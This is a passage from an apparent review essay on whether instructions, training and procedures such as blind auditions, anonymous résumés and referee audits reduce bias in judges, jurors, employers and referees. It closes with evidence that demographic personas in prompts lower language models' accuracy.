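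Among the Black judges, the scores did matter, though the result for verdicts again fell just short of significance (p = .06). Those with a Black preference convicted all 14 White defendants but only 4 of 10 Black ones. Those with a White preference convicted 10 of 12 White defendants and 5 of 8 Black ones, much like their White colleagues.

### Did the judges correct themselves?

Rachlinski and colleagues believe that the White judges saw the term "African American", realised they might be biased and corrected for it. The flashed words did not alert the judges to this risk, so their associations could influence them unchecked. To explain the Black judges' verdicts, the researchers guess that these judges also wanted to avoid bias but worried less about seeming to favour a Black defendant.

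Two earlier experiments make this plausible. In one, doctors with a stronger White preference on the IAT were less likely to recommend a heart treatment for Black patients than for White ones. Among the 67 doctors who had some idea of the study's purpose, the pattern reversed. In the other, people had to decide quickly whether to shoot a figure on a screen who might be holding a gun. White participants in such experiments tend to shoot Black figures more readily, but in this one, those strongly motivated to control prejudice did not, even if the IAT showed a White preference.

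Many of the judges had probably guessed that the study was about race. When one of the researchers asked for a show of hands, most said they had, though nobody kept an exact count. This supports the idea that they were on their guard, but the result may then only describe judges who suspect that researchers are watching. In an interview for the ABA Journal's *How can lawyers fight implicit bias?*, Rachlinski played down this concern. The judges had come for a session on judicial decision-making, and nobody had told them that colleagues were reading a version with the races swapped. He thinks any mention of a defendant's race puts judges on guard, in or out of an experiment.

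In the same interview, Rachlinski said the conviction rate was "80 percent throughout" whatever the defendant's race. That is roughly true of the White judges, but all the judges together convicted 67% of the Black defendants and 84% of the White ones, a significant difference.

Even the White judges' apparent impartiality is uncertain, because only 89 took part. A 95% confidence interval for their decision gap runs from about 24 points in the Black defendant's favour to 11 points against him. Rachlinski and colleagues acknowledge that a thousand judges might have revealed some over- or undercorrection. They also note that the victim's race changed along with the defendant's, so the two versions were not a true counterfactual pair.

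The results also don't show directly that stating the race made the difference. Rachlinski and colleagues report no statistical test of whether IAT scores mattered less in the Barkley case than in the other two. The judges' task also differed, since they chose a penalty for the two boys but decided whether Barkley was guilty. And a judge who treats both defendants alike may have had no bias to correct. The researchers' best evidence against this is the 20-point gap among members of the public, but that gap may be unusually large. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, a review of research on jurors, cites a meta-analysis of 34 mock-jury studies that found only a small racial bias. The bias was stronger when the mock jurors received no judicial instructions, which modestly supports telling people how to judge.

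Correcting for bias is also difficult because people may know the direction of their bias but not its size. Rachlinski and colleagues borrow other psychologists' example of a law partner who suspects that race has lowered her opinion of a Black applicant. She can't tell whether to upgrade him from "should not be hired" to "barely acceptable" or to the best applicant in years. Replication Index's *Anti-Black Bias on the IAT predicts Pro-Black Bias in Behavior* (2019) reanalysed experiments in which members of the public accepted or rejected applicants. Their decisions favoured Black applicants even though their IAT scores indicated a bias against Black people, which could be overcorrection.

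Judges may also see no need for correction. When Rachlinski and colleagues asked 36 administrative law judges at another conference to rate their ability to avoid racial prejudice, 35 put themselves in the better half of the group.

### The dispute over the test

The claim that judges correct a bias assumes that the IAT has detected one, and psychologists have argued for two decades about whether it does. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) reports an average correlation of .50 between people's scores on two occasions. Even Greenwald, who led the team that invented the test, agrees with his co-authors that this is too low to diagnose a person from one sitting. The average of eight sittings is much more reliable, with a correlation of .89, but each judge took the race test once.

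An unreliable test can also hide a real relationship. Measurement error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, so with a reliability of .50, a true correlation of .30 would appear as about .21. The White judges' associations might therefore have had some influence on the Barkley verdicts that the study could not detect.

Critics also question whether a score of zero means no preference. Blanton and colleagues have argued that the point of no preference lies about half a standard deviation above zero, which would mean the test exaggerates how many people have a white preference. Greenwald and his co-authors reject this, citing a meta-analysis of 36 studies. If the critics are right, the figure of 87% for White judges is too high.

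The main dispute is over how well test scores predict behaviour. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of .24 between test scores and behaviour involving Black and White people. The scores therefore account for about 6% of the variation in behaviour (.24 squared). Rachlinski and colleagues relied on this estimate but wrote of "a six percent disparity" in the justice system, which is a different quantity. Test scores can account for 6% of the differences between judges whether the average gap in how judges treat Black and White defendants is large, small or zero.

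Later estimates are lower. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) put the correlation for Black and White targets at about .15. The largest meta-analysis, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), covered 217 research reports on many kinds of groups and found an average of .10 for the standard test. Results varied widely, and the median study had only 40 participants. The average was .37 in a small set of studies with the most suitable methods and .02 in a set with the least suitable. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (2023) found an average of .08 across 250 outcomes, though it relied on self-reports.

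A meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues also weakens the case for correction. If people suppress their associations when they know that a study concerns discrimination, IAT scores should predict behaviour less well when participants know this. The meta-analysis found no such difference. Its measure of awareness is crude, and few of the participants had a judge's reasons to be careful, but the result is evidence against assuming that people generally correct themselves.

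The test's defenders reply that small effects add up. In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) give the example of two groups whose members have a 99% and a 98% chance of success at each of 25 decisions. In the first group, 78% succeed every time, compared with 60% in the second. Two of the three run Project Implicit, the non-profit organisation that develops the test, so they have an interest in its reputation. Oswald and colleagues answered in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that, according to every meta-analysis, the scores predict discrimination poorly.

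The defenders' arithmetic is right, but they assume a difference in treatment, which a correlation does not establish. The same correlation could arise if people with high scores treated both groups equally and people with low scores favoured Black applicants. The Black judges' verdicts roughly fit this pattern.

Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, goes further and argues that the test is just a noisy measure of attitudes that people would report if asked. In a later study, however, *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* (2021), IAT scores helped predict White Americans' support for a Black plaintiff in a hairstyle discrimination case, even after the researchers controlled for participants' self-reported attitudes.

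The comparison between the two versions of the Barkley case does not use the IAT. Whoever is right about the test, the White judges' similar treatment of the two defendants is still evidence, though with a wide margin of error. The explanation that the judges were biased and overcame it does depend on the IAT.

### Later experiments on judges

Rachlinski told the ABA Journal that his group had since run several experiments on sentencing and that "we really just don't see racial disparities". The judges in those experiments received files that were identical except for the defendant's stated race. He said real courts may differ because judges often work in a hurry, especially when setting bail, and because police, prosecutors and probation officers have shaped the file before a judge reads it. *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (2025), a systematic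 review, also lists time pressure, along with ambiguity and limited information, among the conditions that make legal decision makers more prone to implicit bias.

Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) reached a less favorable view of judges in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, a review of experiments and field studies. They concluded that the demographic characteristics of judges and litigants affect decisions, and that judges rely heavily on intuition. Irrelevant numbers other than dice rolls can also affect sentencing. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* describes a similar effect on judges and prosecutors from sentences in unrelated cases.

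Noticing an improper influence is not always enough to resist it. In an experiment by Landsman and Rakos, judges read damaging evidence and an explicit statement that it was inadmissible, but the evidence still affected their decisions, as it did jurors' decisions. Inadmissible evidence may be harder to set aside than race because it is often relevant to what happened. A judge who has read a confession can't easily reason as if it did not exist, whereas Barkley's race had no bearing on whether he acted in self-defence.

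### A prediction for language models

The judges' results suggest that giving a model an impartial role should reduce its bias most when the file states the sensitive feature, and least when the model must infer it from a name, an address or a style of writing. The statement "the applicant is Black" is an obvious cue to apply an instruction about fairness, whereas a surname can affect the decision without race ever coming up in the model's reasoning. This would be a problem for deployers, because real files seldom state a person's race but often contain clues to it.

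The analogy could fail, since a model may not have anything like a judge's vigilance, and an instruction can warn it about surnames in advance. To test the prediction, a tester would run each case in two formats, one that states race and one that only hints at it, with and without the impartial role. Suppose the role cuts the decision gap from 10 points to 2 when the file states race, and from 5 points to 4 when it only hints at race. The role would then have removed 80% of the bias in the first format and 20% in the second, as predicted. A tester who measured only the gaps with the role, 2 and 4 points, might think it worked almost equally well in both formats. A similar percentage reduction in both would count against the prediction.

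## People instructed or trained to be fair

Rachlinski and colleagues think judges can correct for a bias when something alerts them to it. Courts and employers try to alert people to their biases by telling them to be fair or by training them. In the 1980s, psychologists told people to weigh evidence as a judge would, which is the closest human counterpart to an impartiality instruction in a prompt.

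### "Be fair" and "consider the opposite"

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 participants in total. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not. People in this position tend to rate the study that agrees with them as better research, a habit psychologists call biased assimilation.

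Lord and colleagues gave one group no special instruction. They told a second group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and to think of themselves as a judge or juror weighing all the evidence fairly. They told a third group to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had produced the opposite result.

The second group was as biased as people with no instruction, even though it had been given both a rule and a role. The third group was less biased.

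The second experiment was about how people check their impressions of someone's personality. People who want to know whether a stranger is an extravert tend to ask questions like what she does to liven up a party, which makes almost anyone sound extraverted. They seldom ask when she prefers to be alone. Across the two experiments, Lord and colleagues got people to consider the opposite by telling them to and by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent. In both experiments, this corrected the bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A wish to please the researchers can't easily explain the result, because the fairness instruction made the researchers' wishes more obvious.

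Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads a study which found that it did not reduce murders, and notices that the study ignored unemployment. The flaw is real, so pointing it out feels fair, and an instruction to be fair gives her no reason to think again. If she asks how she would have rated the same study with the opposite result, she may realise that she would have forgiven the flaw, which gives her a second judgement to compare with the first. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) reviews several accounts of what happens next. People may average the two judgements, become less certain and move towards the middle, or weigh each outcome by how easily they can imagine it.

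The same contrast appears in research on overconfidence. Telling people to give trivia questions their full attention did not make them less overconfident, and neither did describing overconfidence and telling them to do everything they could to avoid it. Listing reasons their answers might be wrong did reduce it.

### Why trying harder doesn't help much

Most people say they already try to be fair, although an appeal to be fair assumes they don't. Axt and To cite a sample of White American undergraduates in which 93% scored above the midpoint on a scale of personal motivation to avoid prejudice against Black people. In a mock admissions task, rewarding accurate choices with a donation to a charity of the participant's choice did not reduce participants' tendency to favour attractive applicants.

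Telling people that they will have to justify their decisions has worked better. In separate experiments, it reduced favouritism towards participants' own group, bias against a Hispanic student accused of assault, and bias against gay job applicants. Axt and To suspect that it works by changing how people decide rather than by increasing their motivation. In one experiment, groups chose an employee for a home for young offenders, using 16 facts about each applicant. Groups that expected to write a letter explaining their reasoning considered more of the facts and applied them more consistently. Axt and To say that researchers still need to establish why accountability reduces bias when incentives do not.

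Considering the opposite has limits too. It seems to work only when the alternative is believable. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a study of 293 people, participants encouraged to try to disprove their own beliefs about a police investigation judged an innocent suspect's guilt no more accurately than the others. The researchers suggest that a short, demanding instruction can overload people, who then fall back on intuition. Explaining the correct rule may not be enough either. People often accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable, and in an experiment in *Debiasing by instruction*, they still did so after fuller instructions about what it means for a conclusion to follow logically.

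Axt and To list consider-the-opposite among the methods that nobody had yet applied to discrimination between groups. They propose trying it at parole hearings, where board members would have to give reasons for the opposite decision. The proposal is sensible, but the method may not carry over, because rating a study of the death penalty differs from rating a person.

### Naming the bias

The instruction to "be unbiased" doesn't specify which bias to avoid. In the mock admissions task, a warning that listed several possible influences, such as age, race, gender and attractiveness, made no difference.

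Instructions that name a specific bias work slightly better. *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (2019) reports seven experiments in which more than 7,000 participants chose applicants for an honour society based on their academic records. The applicants also differed in attractiveness and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Asking participants to avoid one of these biases reduced it reliably, but only a little (r = .095, less than 1% of the variation), and had almost no effect on the other.

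Telling people which bias to avoid isn't always enough to reduce it. In a mock sentencing task, researchers told participants that a trustworthy-looking face is no guide to behaviour and warned them not to use it, but they relied on faces as much as before. Axt and To's explanation is that people can't tell by introspection what correction they need, like the law partner who was unsure how far to upgrade a Black applicant. *Reactance to Transgressors* describes overcorrection as common among people alerted to a possible bias.

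A single fact is easier to disregard. In a mock-jury experiment, participants read something unflattering about a man accused of assault and were told to ignore it as inadmissible. They thought him more aggressive than other participants did, but were no more likely to convict him. This shows that an instruction can change a decision without changing the impression behind it. The effect isn't dependable, though, since the judges Landsman and Rakos tested were worse at ignoring inadmissible evidence.

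Some awareness training also seems to work. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* reports that the training helped people give up opinions they had formed from a study that turned out to be invented. But these people knew exactly which information was false, unlike an interviewer who vaguely prefers one applicant.

### Feeling objective

Casting someone as an impartial judge might even do harm if it makes them trust their first impressions. In *I Think It, Therefore It's True*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2007) led some participants to think of themselves as objective before they evaluated a job applicant. Among men who held stereotyped beliefs about women, those led to feel objective rated male applicants above female ones. Uhlmann and Cohen argue that this happened because people who feel objective treat whatever they believe as a valid reason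 for a decision.

*Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions*, a Japanese study of male students, repeated the second of Uhlmann and Cohen's experiments and found no significant effects. The researchers suggest that the effect might depend on participants' sex or sense of power, or on how long the feeling of objectivity lasts. The original result might also have been a fluke.

Lindner, Graser and Nosek (2014), in *Age-based hiring discrimination as a function of equity norms and self-perceived objectivity*, tested the idea on age discrimination. Participants evaluated a young or an old applicant for a job that people associate with youth. Some first filled in a questionnaire designed to make them feel objective, and others filled in one designed to make them feel biased. Both questionnaires increased discrimination against the older applicant. This does not fit easily with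 Uhlmann and Cohen's explanation. However, participants tended to reject the suggestion that they were biased, so the second questionnaire may also have made them feel objective.

Lindner and colleagues also showed some participants an equity statement like those in job advertisements. The statement made participants who had not been primed to feel objective keener on both young and old applicants, so the gap between them remained. Participants who already felt objective preferred the younger applicant with or without it. But participants who saw the statement rated expertise as more important to their decisions and age as less important, so anyone reading only their explanations would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

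Many decision makers probably feel objective without any prompting, as the administrative law judges surveyed by Rachlinski and colleagues did. I-am-objective thinking is a plausible risk of an impartial role, but the present evidence does not establish it.

### Instructions to juries

Judges already tell jurors to be impartial, and some courts now add a passage about implicit bias. *Race-Based Jury Instructions* reports that in two recent cases the Supreme Court of Canada recommended jury instructions against racial bias. Such instructions are easy to give, and every juror hears them just before deciding the case.

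Elek and Hannaford-Agor (2014), in *Can Explicit Instructions Reduce Expressions of Implicit Bias?*, tested a jury instruction meant to reduce implicit bias for the National Center for State Courts. Mock jurors read about a case online and gave individual verdicts. The researchers expected to see the bias that Sommers and Ellsworth, who wrote the Barkley case, had found in earlier mock jurors, but jurors who didn't get the instruction treated Black and White defendants alike, so there was no bias for it to reduce.

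This differs from finding a bias that the instruction fails to shift. If the decision gap is 20 points both with and without the instruction, the instruction has failed. If the gap is zero both times, the experiment can show whether the instruction does harm, but not whether it helps. Elek and Hannaford-Agor consider whether people had become more aware of racial bias since the earlier experiments, or were correcting for it unprompted. If mock jurors generally correct themselves, an instruction would be most useful to those who don't, and an average could easily hide that benefit.

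Real jurors also deliberate together. In a later experiment, 639 people formed 123 mock juries and watched a presentation based on a federal drug conspiracy trial. The researchers varied the defendant's race, the informant's race and the instructions. Verdicts did not differ between juries that heard the implicit-bias instruction and those that heard the standard one, regardless of the defendant's or informant's race. Again, there was no overall bias against Black defendants.

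Even this experiment was small for testing whether an instruction narrows a racial gap. The test compares the gap with the instruction to the gap without it, which means dividing the juries into four groups of about 31. If half the juries in each group convicted, the 95% margin of error on the change in the gap would be about 35 percentage points either way, so the experiment would almost certainly fail to detect an instruction that halved a 20-point gap.

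Some jurors do have a measurable bias. The Pulse's *Can You Reliably Ask Jurors Not to Be Biased?*, a law firm's blog post, describes a 2025 experiment by Lawrence and colleagues in which mock jurors with stronger openly stated racial biases gave less favourable verdicts to Black plaintiffs, but not to White ones. The post concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether general instructions help. That seems right, since no experiment described here shows that such instructions reduce racial bias in verdicts, and the two main tests found no overall bias to reduce.

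### What training achieves

Training can do more than an instruction because it lasts long enough to change people's associations or teach them a skill. Most research on training has tried to change associations.

*Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences: I* (Lai, Marini, Lehr and colleagues, 2014) compared 17 short interventions in 17,021 participants, using the Implicit Association Test. Eight lowered the average implicit preference for white people. Vivid examples that contradicted the stereotype worked well, as did repeatedly pairing Black faces with good things. Asking people to reflect on egalitarian values, the intervention closest to an appeal for fairness, did not work.

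In the second part of *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, Lai, Skinner, Cooley and colleagues (2016) tested nine interventions on 6,321 participants. All nine immediately lowered implicit preference scores, but none had a detectable effect several hours to several days later. One of the nine was a sham, so an immediate drop in the score does not necessarily mean that an association has weakened.

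*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai, Axt and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. The procedures usually changed scores on implicit measures by less than a third of a standard deviation and had trivial effects on behaviour. Changes in scores did not account for changes in behaviour. Most of the studies used one brief session, so longer programmes might do more. But the results undermine the usual rationale for implicit-bias training, that weakening people's implicit associations will make their decisions fairer.

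*The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean, Engel and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a one-day course that the New York City Police Department gave its officers in 2018 and 2019. Units took the course in a random order, so the researchers could compare trained officers with those still waiting. They found too little evidence to conclude that the course reduced racial disparities in enforcement. Those disparities depend on much besides officers' attitudes, including where commanders send patrols, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

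Training people in the decision itself has worked better. In another contest, researchers tested 30 interventions against the attractiveness bias in mock admissions. In the most effective one, participants practised on other applications and learned immediately whether they had judged each one correctly. The bias towards trustworthy-looking faces, which had persisted despite a warning, also shrank in an economic game after participants saw untrustworthy-looking people behave well.

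This kind of training is hard to provide at work. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether it rained, and their forecasts are very accurate. A hiring manager never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done. Skill may not transfer either, since forecasters were more overconfident than university students on general-knowledge questions, so practice at judging applications fairly might not make anyone fairer in an interview.

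### Which features make an instruction work

The best-supported approach is to give people a specific mental task. Asking how the same study would look with the opposite result, listing reasons for being wrong and preparing to explain a choice each reduced some bias. Naming the bias also helps, but the measured benefit is small, and the warning about faces had no benefit.

The evidence for giving the instruction shortly before the decision is less direct. It comes mainly from how quickly the effects faded in Lai and colleagues' research, which measured associations rather than decisions. Jurors hear their instructions just before they deliberate, and that timing alone has not produced a measurable benefit.

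An instruction with all three features might tell an interviewer to ask himself, before rejecting a woman, whether he would have rejected a man with the same record. This is a counterfactual pair, but he has to imagine the man. If he believes that men with her record are usually more committed to the job, he will imagine a more committed man, and he can answer honestly and still reject her.

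## Auditions, job applications and refereeing under changed procedures

The interviewer who has to imagine that a female applicant is male still sees her name. His employer could remove the name from the form, give him a fixed scoring sheet, or count the men and women he rejects. These procedural measures change what decision makers see, must do or may decide, so they rely less on decision makers' ability to correct themselves. Some of the best-known evidence on them comes from orchestras, French employers and professional basketball.

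### Musicians behind a screen

Until about 1970, the music directors of the great American orchestras largely handpicked their players, and many famous conductors said that women were worse musicians. Most orchestras then began to advertise vacancies widely, put players on the hiring committees, and hold auditions behind a screen, often a heavy cloth that let sound through. Some rolled out a carpet so that the jury would not hear a woman's shoes, or asked her to take them off while a manager made the sound of footsteps.

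Women made up about 10% of orchestras' new hires before 1970 and about 35% in the 1990s. Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, tried to measure how much of this rise came from the audition screen, since more women were also applying. They obtained audition records for 7,065 musicians from eight orchestras, and lists of players from eleven.

In a simple comparison, women did slightly better than men in auditions where the jury could see them at some stage, and slightly worse in fully blind ones. Goldin and Rouse suspected that the screen had encouraged weaker female players to apply, but they could not show this directly. They therefore compared each musician's results behind a screen with the same musician's results in full view. If the same women do better behind the screen and the same men do not, a difference in talent is unlikely to be the reason.

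| Share who advanced or won | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary round (no semifinal to follow) | 28.6% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| Semifinal | 38.5% | 56.8% | 36.8% | 29.5% |
| Final | 23.5% | 8.7% | 0% | 13.3% |
| Whole audition | 2.7% | 1.7% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

In the last row, "no screen" means that the jury could see the candidates in at least one round. The table leaves out preliminary rounds that led to a semifinal, because only three of those were held without a screen.

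The paper's most famous claim is that the screen increased a woman's chance of getting through certain preliminary rounds by 50%. The figure probably comes from the first row, since 28.6% is about one and a half times 19.3%. Goldin and Rouse also wrote that the screen made women several times as likely to win the final round. That claim is based on very few performances, as women won four of 17 behind a screen and two of 23 without one.

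After adjusting for the year and other factors, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen raised women's chances relative to men's by 11 percentage points in those preliminary rounds (95% confidence interval about −2 to 24) and by 33 points in finals (−2 to 69). In semifinals, they estimated that it lowered women's relative chances by 24 points, and the statistical evidence for this was about as strong as for the other two estimates. They suggest that juries may have wanted more women in the finals and could favour them only when they saw who was playing. Over whole auditions, the estimated benefit to women was about 1 point, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. A 1-point benefit would matter a great deal when fewer than 3% of candidates win, but this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

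Politicians and TED speakers repeated the findings for years. In 2019 the statistician Andrew Gelman complained that he could not work out where the 50% came from. Reason's *Junk science* quotes his objection to "making a big deal about point estimates" with such large standard errors, and cites a large randomised trial by the Australian government as contradicting the study. In The Japan Times' *Blind auditions help women succeed* (2019), Goldin replied that the number came from people who had auditioned both ways, which fits the first row of the table. According to Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019), Gelman also acknowledged that Goldin and Rouse had been clear about the paper's limits. Their abstract mentions both the large standard errors and the result in the opposite direction. The popular version drops these caveats and is much too confident, since the data are compatible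 with either a large benefit to women or almost none.

Newer evidence suggests that averaging over all instruments may be misleading. Parodi, Périvier and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating Equality of Opportunities*, collected records of 322 hiring competitions at 13 French orchestras and analysed 1,339 performances from later rounds. When the jury could see the players, it favoured whichever sex usually plays the instrument. For an instrument whose players are 10% female, the researchers' coefficients imply that a woman's odds of going through were about half a man's when the jury could see them, and about one and a half times a man's behind a screen. For an instrument whose players are 75% female, the pattern reversed and men gained from the screen. The screen made little difference for balanced instruments.

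Parodi and colleagues think female trombonists do better than male ones behind a screen because weaker women gave up years earlier, while men of the same standard carried on. If so, a jury that passed equal shares of male and female trombonists would still be underrating the women. The orchestras chose which rounds to screen, so the screened rounds may have differed in other ways. But a general difference between rounds would not easily explain an effect that changes direction with the instrument.

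When the Hubble Space Telescope's reviewers stopped seeing who had written each proposal, women became more likely than men to get observing time, for the first time in 18 years of records. The Japan Times reports that more time also went to researchers at lesser-known institutions. This is a before-and-after comparison at a single telescope, so other changes could have contributed.

### Job applications without names

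Hiding a candidate's identity can only remove a bias that exists. Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, combined 37 American experiments in which researchers sent employers a total of 243,202 fictitious applications. They found no significant gender discrimination overall, but important differences between types of occupation. Removing applicants' sex could therefore help women in some occupations and men in others, much as the screen did for French musicians.

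In France, hiding names on résumés hurt the minority candidates it was meant to help. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) evaluated a trial that the public employment service ran with firms that chose to take part. According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, a case study from a research network that promotes randomised trials, the researchers randomly assigned each vacancy at these firms to ordinary or anonymous résumés. The anonymous résumés left out the applicant's name, sex, age, address and marital status. "Minority" candidates were immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods.

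With ordinary résumés, minority candidates were 2.4 percentage points less likely than others to get an interview. With anonymous ones, the gap widened by 10.7 points, to about 13. According to rounded figures in The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, minority candidates' chances of an interview fell from one in 10 to one in 22, while other candidates' rose from one in eight to one in six. The firms held as many interviews and made as many job offers as before, so the change affected who got them.

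One of the two explanations Behaghel and colleagues give is that recruiters had been making allowances. Suppose a recruiter deducts ten points from an applicant who has been out of work for a year, but only four if the applicant comes from a district with few jobs. If the address is removed, she can still see the year out of work but not the reason to treat it as less serious, so she deducts ten from every applicant with such a gap.

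The other explanation is that the firms chose to take part. A firm that volunteers for a trial against discrimination is probably better disposed towards minority candidates than one that declines, so anonymity there mostly prevents favourable treatment. Anonymity might help minority candidates at a firm that throws away applications with foreign names, but few such firms would volunteer. The trial is therefore good evidence about voluntary schemes but weak evidence about compulsory ones.

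Krause and colleagues observed a similar loss among new economics PhDs. Women were more likely than men to get interviews through ordinary applications, and the advantage disappeared when the applications were anonymous.

Anonymity made the French recruiters impartial in the sense of ignoring names and addresses, but it made outcomes for the two groups much less equal. An employer who wants applicants' backgrounds to count in their favour should not anonymise applications.

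### Basketball referees

Referees cannot work behind a screen, but their decisions are unusually well recorded. In *Racial Discrimination Among NBA Referees*, Price and Wolfers (2007) used records from the National Basketball Association, the top American league, which assigns crews of referees to games essentially arbitrarily. The same player therefore meets crews of different racial make-up for reasons unrelated to how he plays. They found that crews called more fouls on players of the other race, and that the difference was large enough to affect which teams won.

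*Calling Foul on NBA Racism* (Zeeberg, 2007) reports that Black players received 0.12 to 0.20 more fouls per 48 minutes under three White referees than under Black ones, an increase of 2.5% to 4.5%. A game lasts 48 minutes, so a Black player who never left the court would get one extra foul every five to eight games. No referee could notice so small a difference in his own work, however honestly he tried, and it became visible only when someone added up many seasons.

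In May 2007 the study reached the front page of the *New York Times*, and star players commented on it. Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018), in *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, compared the years before and after this publicity. The bias was still present from 2003 to 2006, after the original data ended, but was gone from 2007 to 2010. According to a Brookings summary of the research, also titled *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, the league reported that it had never spoken to the referees about the study or changed their training or incentives.

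The cause remains uncertain. The summary favours the explanation that referees made decisions differently once they knew about the bias. The published version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* also allows for pressure from the league and for players who adjusted their behaviour. The news reached every referee at once, so there was no comparison group. A baseball study by Parsons and colleagues offers some support, finding that umpires' racially biased calls stopped when cameras were checking their accuracy.

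From the publicity, the referees learned which bias they had, its direction and its rough size, none of which people learn from an instruction to be fair. They also learned that economists could check them again. One good report might be enough if knowing about the bias changed their decisions, but someone has to keep measuring it if the scrutiny was what changed them.

### What courts could adopt

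Wistrich and Rachlinski (2017), in *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making*, recommend several procedural measures to judges, including audits of their decisions, feedback, checklists and written opinions, partly because judges cannot reliably tell what has influenced them. In an experiment, administrative law judges set damages for a secretary whose employer had fired her after she complained about ethnic insults. All the judges read her testimony that she had seen a similar case on a television show. Half also read that the plaintiff on television had won $415,300. The median award was $6,250 without that number and $50,000 with it. Of a separate group of appellate judges, 87% said that admitting the testimony would have been a harmless error.

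Even the form of the question can alter the sentence a judge chooses. When researchers asked judges for an appropriate sentence in one case, those answering in years chose nine years, while those answering in months chose 63 months, or just over five years. A court could reduce such arbitrary differences by fixing the unit and giving every judge the same scale.

Most evidence for structured decisions comes from studies of people who aren't judges. Research on job interviews suggests that asking candidates similar questions makes comparing them more accurate. Axt and Lai had participants select students for an honour society, some with unlimited time and some with less than two seconds per applicant. The hurried participants made more mistakes and discriminated more, because their mistakes tended to favour attractive applicants. Suppose 60 of every 100 mistakes favour attractive people and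 40 favour unattractive ones, an excess of 20. Halving the number of mistakes leaves 30 and 20, an excess of 10. More time, or a checklist that prevents mistakes, can therefore halve the discrimination without changing anyone's preferences.

The best evidence on audits comes from sport. A judge could record the guideline range, the sentence and the defendant's race in every case and look for a pattern, but one judge's cases may be too few. If a judge sentences 100 Black and 100 White defendants and sends about half of each group to prison, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so a real gap of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Courts would have to pool cases over years or across judges, and pooling across judges can hide individual biases that run in opposite directions.

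### When each kind of measure fails

**Removing information** works best when the hidden feature is irrelevant to the decision and nothing else reveals it. A screen suits an audition because the jury needs only the sound, though a player's shoes could still reveal that she was a woman. The French trial shows the danger of hiding information that changes the meaning of the rest. Sometimes the decision maker has to see the information to exclude it. Wistrich and Rachlinski point out that a judge can keep inadmissible evidence from a jury, but has to read it to rule on it and may then have to decide the case.

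A screen also cannot undo anything that happened before the audition. If a school gives boys better instruments and more lessons, a blind audition at the end of the year will still favor the boys who benefited. The screen may even make the result harder to challenge, because the winner can say that nobody knew who was playing.

Limiting discretion helps when similar cases get different treatment because people weigh the same facts differently. It fails when the rule itself is unfair, as with the 100-to-1 sentencing ratio between crack and powder cocaine. Discretion can also move to someone else, for example from judges to prosecutors. Similarly, a scoring sheet for interviews achieves little if a manager decides informally who gets an interview.

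Measuring results requires many comparable decisions and a defensible standard for comparing them. Basketball has both, because the league assigns referees almost arbitrarily and records every foul. Sentencing has enough decisions, but researchers still disagree about which differences between defendants to adjust for. Measurement also changes nothing unless someone responds to it. The national press was watching basketball referees, but few hiring managers will ever get that kind of attention.

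An employer could combine these measures by having recruiters score anonymous applications first, then see the names and check whether the shortlist has left out a group for reasons they consider unfair. This would let the French recruiters make allowances again, but it would also give a prejudiced recruiter a second chance to discriminate. If the employer kept both the blind scores and the final list, it could at least see what changed once the names appeared.

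## Language models given a demographic persona

A deployer can give a language model a persona by writing a sentence such as "You are a religious person" in the system prompt. If one sentence can change how well a model reasons, assigning it an impartial role might also change how fairly it decides. But a model given a religion or a disability may also adopt stereotypes about religious or disabled people.

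### Worse answers in character

Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Runs Deep*, gave 19 personas to ChatGPT-3.5 and a smaller set to three other models. The personas covered race, gender, religion, disability and politics. The models then answered questions from 24 datasets on subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming. Most of the results below come from the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. Those scores are averaged over three wordings of the persona instruction, with three runs of each. The baseline was the persona "a human", which did about as well as no persona.

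The physically disabled and religious personas scored more than 35% below this baseline. These drops are relative, so a fall from 60% to 39% correct would be a 35% drop. The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant overall drop. On college chemistry the religious persona scored 69% lower, and on high-school world history the disabled persona scored 64% lower. Yet when the researchers asked the model directly whether disabled people are worse at maths, it rejected the idea.

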